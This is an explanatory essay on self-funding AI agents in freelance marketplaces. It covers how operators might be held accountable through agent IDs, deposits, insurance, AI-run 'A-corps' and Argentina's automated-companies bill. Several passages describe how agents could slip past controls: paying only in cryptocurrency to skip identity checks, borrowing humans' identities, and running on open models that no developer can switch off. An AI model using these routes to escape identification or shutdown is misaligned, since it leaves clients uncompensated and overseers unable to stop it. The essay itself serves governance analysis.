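Three arguments against worrying much about self-supporting agents are that they do poor work, earn almost nothing and can't pass identity checks. The first has weakened most, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in July 2026 and an agent that can choose its jobs needs to be good at only a few kinds of work. Fabrius failed its trial with the supplement company but still found a paid role.

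Earnings were still very low. *What Happens When an AI Agent Tries to Get a Job* (sami openlife, 2026) is a public log by an agent called sami, or by whoever writes in its name. It reports four bids in four days on NEAR's market, each against 17 to 29 rivals, and no income. The agent had $600, which it estimated would last about 27 days at roughly $22 a day. At ClawGig's early prices of $3 to $12 a job, after the site's 10% fee, it would have needed about two to eight jobs a day to cover that. Edvisage Global's agent checked ClawGig all night and found no open jobs in any category.

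These are two anecdotes, and Edvisage Global sells add-ons for agents. But its costs suggest that low earnings may not stop an agent that spends little. Assessing a job and drafting a bid cost about $0.002, so the $1 daily limit would have covered 500 attempts. Doing the work cost about $0.05 per job. At those costs, excluding server rent, the agent could wait for months, though a cheap model is also more likely to produce work that clients refuse.

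Conway's founder, Sigil Wen, presented one agent as the first AI to earn its own existence. Blockworks' *Thursday links* reported that the agent's wallet held 42.17 USDC. At sami's rate of spending, that would last less than two days. *Personality Self-Replicators* says that some agents do succeed in funding themselves, but that it is very hard to tell real earnings from hype, partly because people sell guides to making money with OpenClaw.

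Identity checks have worked better, at least where somebody applies them. Fabrius couldn't get past the request for a Social Security number without Botero. But an agent can avoid many of these checks by using only cryptocurrency, and Conway says it sells computing and access to AI models with no account or identity check. Bankless notes that nobody has verified whether Conway can do this on a meaningful scale. People can also lend an agent their names, as some Americans did for North Korean workers, and a few might do it for free because they like the idea of an independent AI.

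Another obstacle, raised in the discussion under *Personality Self-Replicators*, was that only a few companies supplied models good enough to run an agent for long, and those companies could cut off an agent that misbehaved. One commenter added that the models were expensive and that an OpenClaw agent kept stopping to ask for permission. But the commenter expected open models, which anyone can download and modify, to be good enough within six to nine months.

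That forecast now looks reasonable. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It may be different for finding clients and doing their work, but if it is similar, an agent could soon run on a model that no developer can switch off. The agent would still need to rent a machine, and the machine's owner could shut the agent down if they noticed anything wrong.

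## Proposals for making agents answerable: identifiers, insurance and legal personhood

Anyone harmed by the agent Octavius Fabrius could have found its operator, Dan Botero, because he gave interviews about it. A client who buys a translation from an agent on NEAR's market may know only the agent's username, and even if the client finds the operator, the operator may have no money. Identifiers would help people find the operator, and bonds and insurance would help them get compensated. Some lawyers think a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI, could do both.

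### A tail number for each agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems carry IDs, much as each aircraft has a tail number linked to its maintenance record. The ID contains a unique string and can link to a description of the model, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of agents that created the system or that the system created.

The string identifies an instance, roughly one session with one user, because thousands of people may run the same model for different purposes. Technical fingerprints of the model can't tell instances apart because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, two agents from the same release share the same hash, a code calculated from the model's weights.

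A session ID alone would do little for the heater company, though, because an operator could start a new session for every job, each with an empty list of incidents. The company needs a link to the operator, which Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. This means checking who a person or firm is, then tying that identity to the agent or its actions. The researchers expect customers on platforms like Upwork to be more willing to buy if they know that a person is ultimately responsible.

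The operator's name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when a client needs to make a claim, in the way that internet providers identify customers for criminal investigations. On the heater job, access might work like this:

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| The model, its past incidents, and whether a verified operator stands behind it | Any client the agent bids to |
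| Other agents that worked on the manual | The client and the marketplace |
| The operator's name and address | The intermediary, which releases them in a serious dispute |
| The operator's instructions and other clients' files | Nobody, unless a court orders it |

If the operator's agent passes the safety chapter to a cheaper agent, which then gets the curtain distance wrong, an investigator could follow the links between the agents' IDs back to the operator. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user can break such a link by copying the text into a new session by hand.

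An ID could also carry a certificate, such as a statement that a person reviews the agent's work. The certificate's value depends on who issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

### What companies have built so far

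In May 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities in a company's own systems, and it opened the product for public testing that November. Other developers combine decentralized identifiers, which don't depend on a central provider, with verifiable credentials, digitally signed statements that an agent could show to any website. Agentverse, a platform from the company Fetch.ai, had more than 36,000 agents in its public registry by March 2026, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026). Each entry lists an agent's address and abilities, which helps other agents find it, but doesn't identify whom a client could sue.

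According to Dey and Viradecha, it is unresolved whether an agent from one platform can prove its identity and reputation on another. Many identifiers are local, and *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that a local identifier has meaning only within the system that issued it. An agent banned from one marketplace for bad translations can therefore join another with no history. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found no technical standard covering the whole process by which a person's authority passes to an agent and then to other agents.

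Blycha and colleagues found no government identity scheme in force that covers AI agents, although a Vietnamese draft law would give software an electronic identity that can be linked to its owner.

IDs would be cheap to issue. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automates security certificates for websites, so that people who run their own agents could get IDs too. Privacy is a bigger problem. A log of everything an agent does could expose its operator's clients and prices, and attackers could use the IDs to pick valuable targets.

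The main weakness of agent IDs is that an undisclosed agent has no reason to show one. If its operator uploads the work by hand, the marketplace sees only the operator's account. People can also lend their IDs to others. Blycha and colleagues want businesses to turn away unregistered agents, and accept that the benefit depends on how many agents are registered. Chan and colleagues more cautiously recommend limited trials in which services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps restricting how much those agents can do.

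### A deposit the operator can lose

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent an identifier. The standard level also records details such as the agent's function and the deployer responsible for it, and offers legal protections in return. Full registration requires someone to post a surety bond, a guarantee that pays out if the agent's side fails to meet its obligations. On a single freelance job, a cash deposit would have much the same effect.

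Suppose it costs the operator $60 to have somebody check the heater manual against the German. Without a check, 30% of her agent's translations contain a serious mistake, and with one, 5% do. Clients notice half of the serious mistakes in time to get their money back. (All of these figures are invented.) Checking then reduces her chance of having to refund the job by 12.5 percentage points:

(0.30 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.125

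If she can lose only the $400 fee, checking saves her $50 on average, which is less than the $60 it costs. If she could also lose a $100 deposit, checking would save her $62.50 on average, so she would make more money by doing it. Any deposit above $80 would make checking worthwhile.

The size of the deposit depends heavily on how many mistakes clients notice. If they notice only a quarter, it has to exceed $560, which is more than she earns from the job. A smaller deposit held for longer may work better. The heater company that finds the mistake on day 30 has lost its escrow, but it could still claim a deposit that the marketplace keeps for 90 days.

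Deposits tie up more money for operators who do many jobs at once. With a $100 deposit per job, a translator with two open jobs ties up $200, while an operator whose agent has 100 open jobs ties up $10,000. This difference is useful because a flaw in the agent could affect all 100 clients before anyone notices. However, even $200 could keep out an honest newcomer with no savings.

Somebody also has to decide when the operator has failed. Werbach would have the bond posted through a smart contract, which can't check whether a translation is good. If the bond goes to the client, a dishonest client can reject good work and collect an extra $100. Paying it into a common fund would remove that incentive but leave the client with only a refund. Either way, $100 covers very little of the $6,500 it costs to replace the heater manuals.

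### Insurance for a $600 web shop

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when a professional's mistake costs a client money. Lawmakers could require it for operators, as most countries do for drivers. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for some robots, along with a register and a compensation fund.

In the earlier example, one in 500 web shops built by an agent had a leak that cost $50,000. An insurer would need $100 per shop to pay the claims. If it adds 40% for its expenses and profit, the premium is $140, almost a quarter of the operator's $600 fee. If she runs the $30 test that catches 80% of leaks, the expected claims fall to $20 and the premium to $28. She then pays $58 for the test and the premium instead of $140, so even an operator who doesn't care about her client has a reason to run the test.

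This works only if the insurer can confirm that she ran the test. Otherwise she could pay the low premium, skip the test and leave the insurer with the losses. The insurer also needs to know how often agents fail, which can change with each new model. Werbach hopes registration would provide enough information for an insurance market to develop without a government mandate.

A bigger difficulty is that agents built on the same model, unlike human programmers, can all start making the same mistake at once. An insurer covering 10,000 web shops would normally expect 20 leaks, or $1 million in claims. If an update makes the agent skip the check ten times as often, the insurer faces $10 million in claims from the same shops.

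The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* groups possible losses from AI agents according to which existing insurance policies cover similar losses. In one scenario, an agent tells another agent about its operator's current clients, which could lead to claims under both cyber insurance and errors and omissions insurance.

Such a policy may not pay, however. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, in professional liability and some other policies. Even an operator who has been insured for years therefore has reason to check the wording when she renews.

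Other companies have started selling cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's market in London for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected, and the start-up AIUC began combining insurance for agents with audits. Both were aimed at businesses that develop or use AI, not at individual freelancers doing small jobs. A marketplace might be able to buy group cover for its sellers and pass on the cost by adding a few dollars to the price of each job.

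Compulsory insurance would still miss operators who don't admit to using an agent. Professional policies also commonly exclude deliberate dishonesty. If an operator promised to translate every line herself but used an agent, her insurer might refuse to pay for the agent's mistake, and the heater company could claim only against her.

### A company run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name.

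An A-corp acts through a secret digital key. The agent that holds the key can give other agents permissions limited to certain tasks or a certain amount of spending. On the heater job, the main agent might let one agent read the manual and another spend up to $20 on a technical dictionary. Once the heater company's software checks the signature on the offer, the company has a contract with the A-corp. If an agent exceeds its instructions while using the A-corp's credentials, the A-corp is still responsible. It can't blame the agent, because the agent has no legal identity of its own.

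Every A-corp would have to disclose its owners, partly so that victims could trace it to a person. Many American states let people form a limited liability company without naming the owners, so operators can already use one to conceal their identity. A client would be better off dealing with an A-corp than with such a company.

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence agents directly. They argue that an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it has a reason to avoid mistakes that would make its A-corp lose either. They compare this with the law on employees, who can be personally liable for wrongdoing that their employer's shareholders could not have prevented. The argument requires only that agents respond to incentives, not that they be conscious. Salib and Goldstein had earlier made a related safety argument that AIs with property and contract rights would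 gain more from cooperating with people than from fighting them.

The usual objection to legal personhood is that operators and developers would use it to shed responsibility. Limited liability makes that a real risk, because an A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had put into it. Suppose an A-corp with $1,000 builds the web shop. A leak costs $50,000, but the A-corp can lose only $1,000, so with one leak in 500 shops its expected loss is $2 per shop. The $30 test would save it $1.60. It would skip the test, even though the test prevents an average of $80 in losses. To make the test worth running, the A-corp would need at least $18,750 to lose:

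0.80 × $18,750 ÷ 500 = $30

Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay in some cases, for example when they deliberately give a company too little money to cover its likely debts. They are also willing to make owners fully liable if limited liability works badly. They favor starting with limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but it would most attract operators who expect to cause more harm than they can pay for. Requiring each A-corp to have insurance or a minimum amount of money would reduce that problem but make A-corps less useful for small jobs.

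They also expect badly run A-corps to lose their money and close, leaving better-managed ones. That may happen over time, but clients would bear much of the cost of each failure.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements rather than such large changes, because AI creates distinctive liability problems mainly when systems are complex or benefit third parties. If a translated manual contains a wrong number, contract law already determines who is responsible. An A-corp would help the client only if it had more money than the translator.

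### Electronic persons and Argentina's automated companies

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that robots were not comparable to companies because people direct companies. The roboticist Noel Sharkey accused manufacturers of trying to escape responsibility for their machines. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

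On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to allow something closer to an A-corp: automated companies run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and pay out of its own assets for harm its agents cause, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), also by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib.

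The minister responsible, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) describes concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

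Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support the idea but think the bill is too weak, calling its naming rule "a label, not a leash". They argue that without a registry of owners and digital keys, a victim may be unable to show which company's agent did the damage. A client on a freelance site would at least know the company's name, because it would appear on the contract.

The government changed course on August 19, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a responsible party. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) connects the change to weeks of objections. The final wording was still open, and the Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), the responsible party could be a human or another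 company. If it can be a company, an operator could make one company with no money responsible for another, and neither could pay a client's claim.

Some American states have barred legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These bans might not affect an A-corp, because the legal person is the company and not the AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI from owning property or serving as a company's officer or director, which would rule out most of what Arbel and colleagues propose.

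### Making the marketplace check or pay

Marketplaces could also take on some of the responsibility. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require certain important services to ask AI systems for an ID. They list crowdwork platforms among the places where IDs may be justified, because an agent there can persuade people to do things for it.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires marketplaces where consumers buy from traders to collect each trader's name, address, identity document and payment details, although small platforms are exempt. The heater company isn't a consumer, so the rule doesn't protect it. Extending the rule to business clients would change little at Upwork but a lot on NEAR's market, where agents can register anonymously. Automated identity checks usually cost a few dollars per seller, which is small compared with a $400 job but more than many agents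 earn per job.

A tougher rule would make the marketplace pay when it can't identify the operator. The EU's new product liability law does this for some injuries, but not for a business's losses from bad work. Britain has a similar arrangement for road accidents, in which the insurer-funded Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers.

A freelance marketplace could pay for such a fund with a small levy on each job. A 0.1% levy on the $914 million of work that went through Upwork in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $914,000, enough to refund about 2,285 translations at $400 each or cover 18 leaks like the one at the teapot shop. The levy on each of those translations would be 40 cents. The fund would also attract fraud, since someone with two accounts could hire themselves for $5,000, abandon the seller's account and claim the money. It would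 therefore need a limit on each claim and proof that the job was real.

Marketplaces have reasonable arguments against paying. Judging every kind of work is difficult, and a levy makes careful sellers pay for careless ones. Clients might also take less care over whom they hire. If the risk were high, a marketplace might admit only sellers with long track records.

Those are good arguments against making a marketplace guarantee the quality of every job. They are much weaker against making it pay when it can't identify the seller, because the marketplace decides what people must prove before they open an account. A marketplace that checked its sellers properly would rarely have to pay. But the heater company would get nothing under this rule if the marketplace gave it the name and address of a real translator with no insurance and $300 in the bank.
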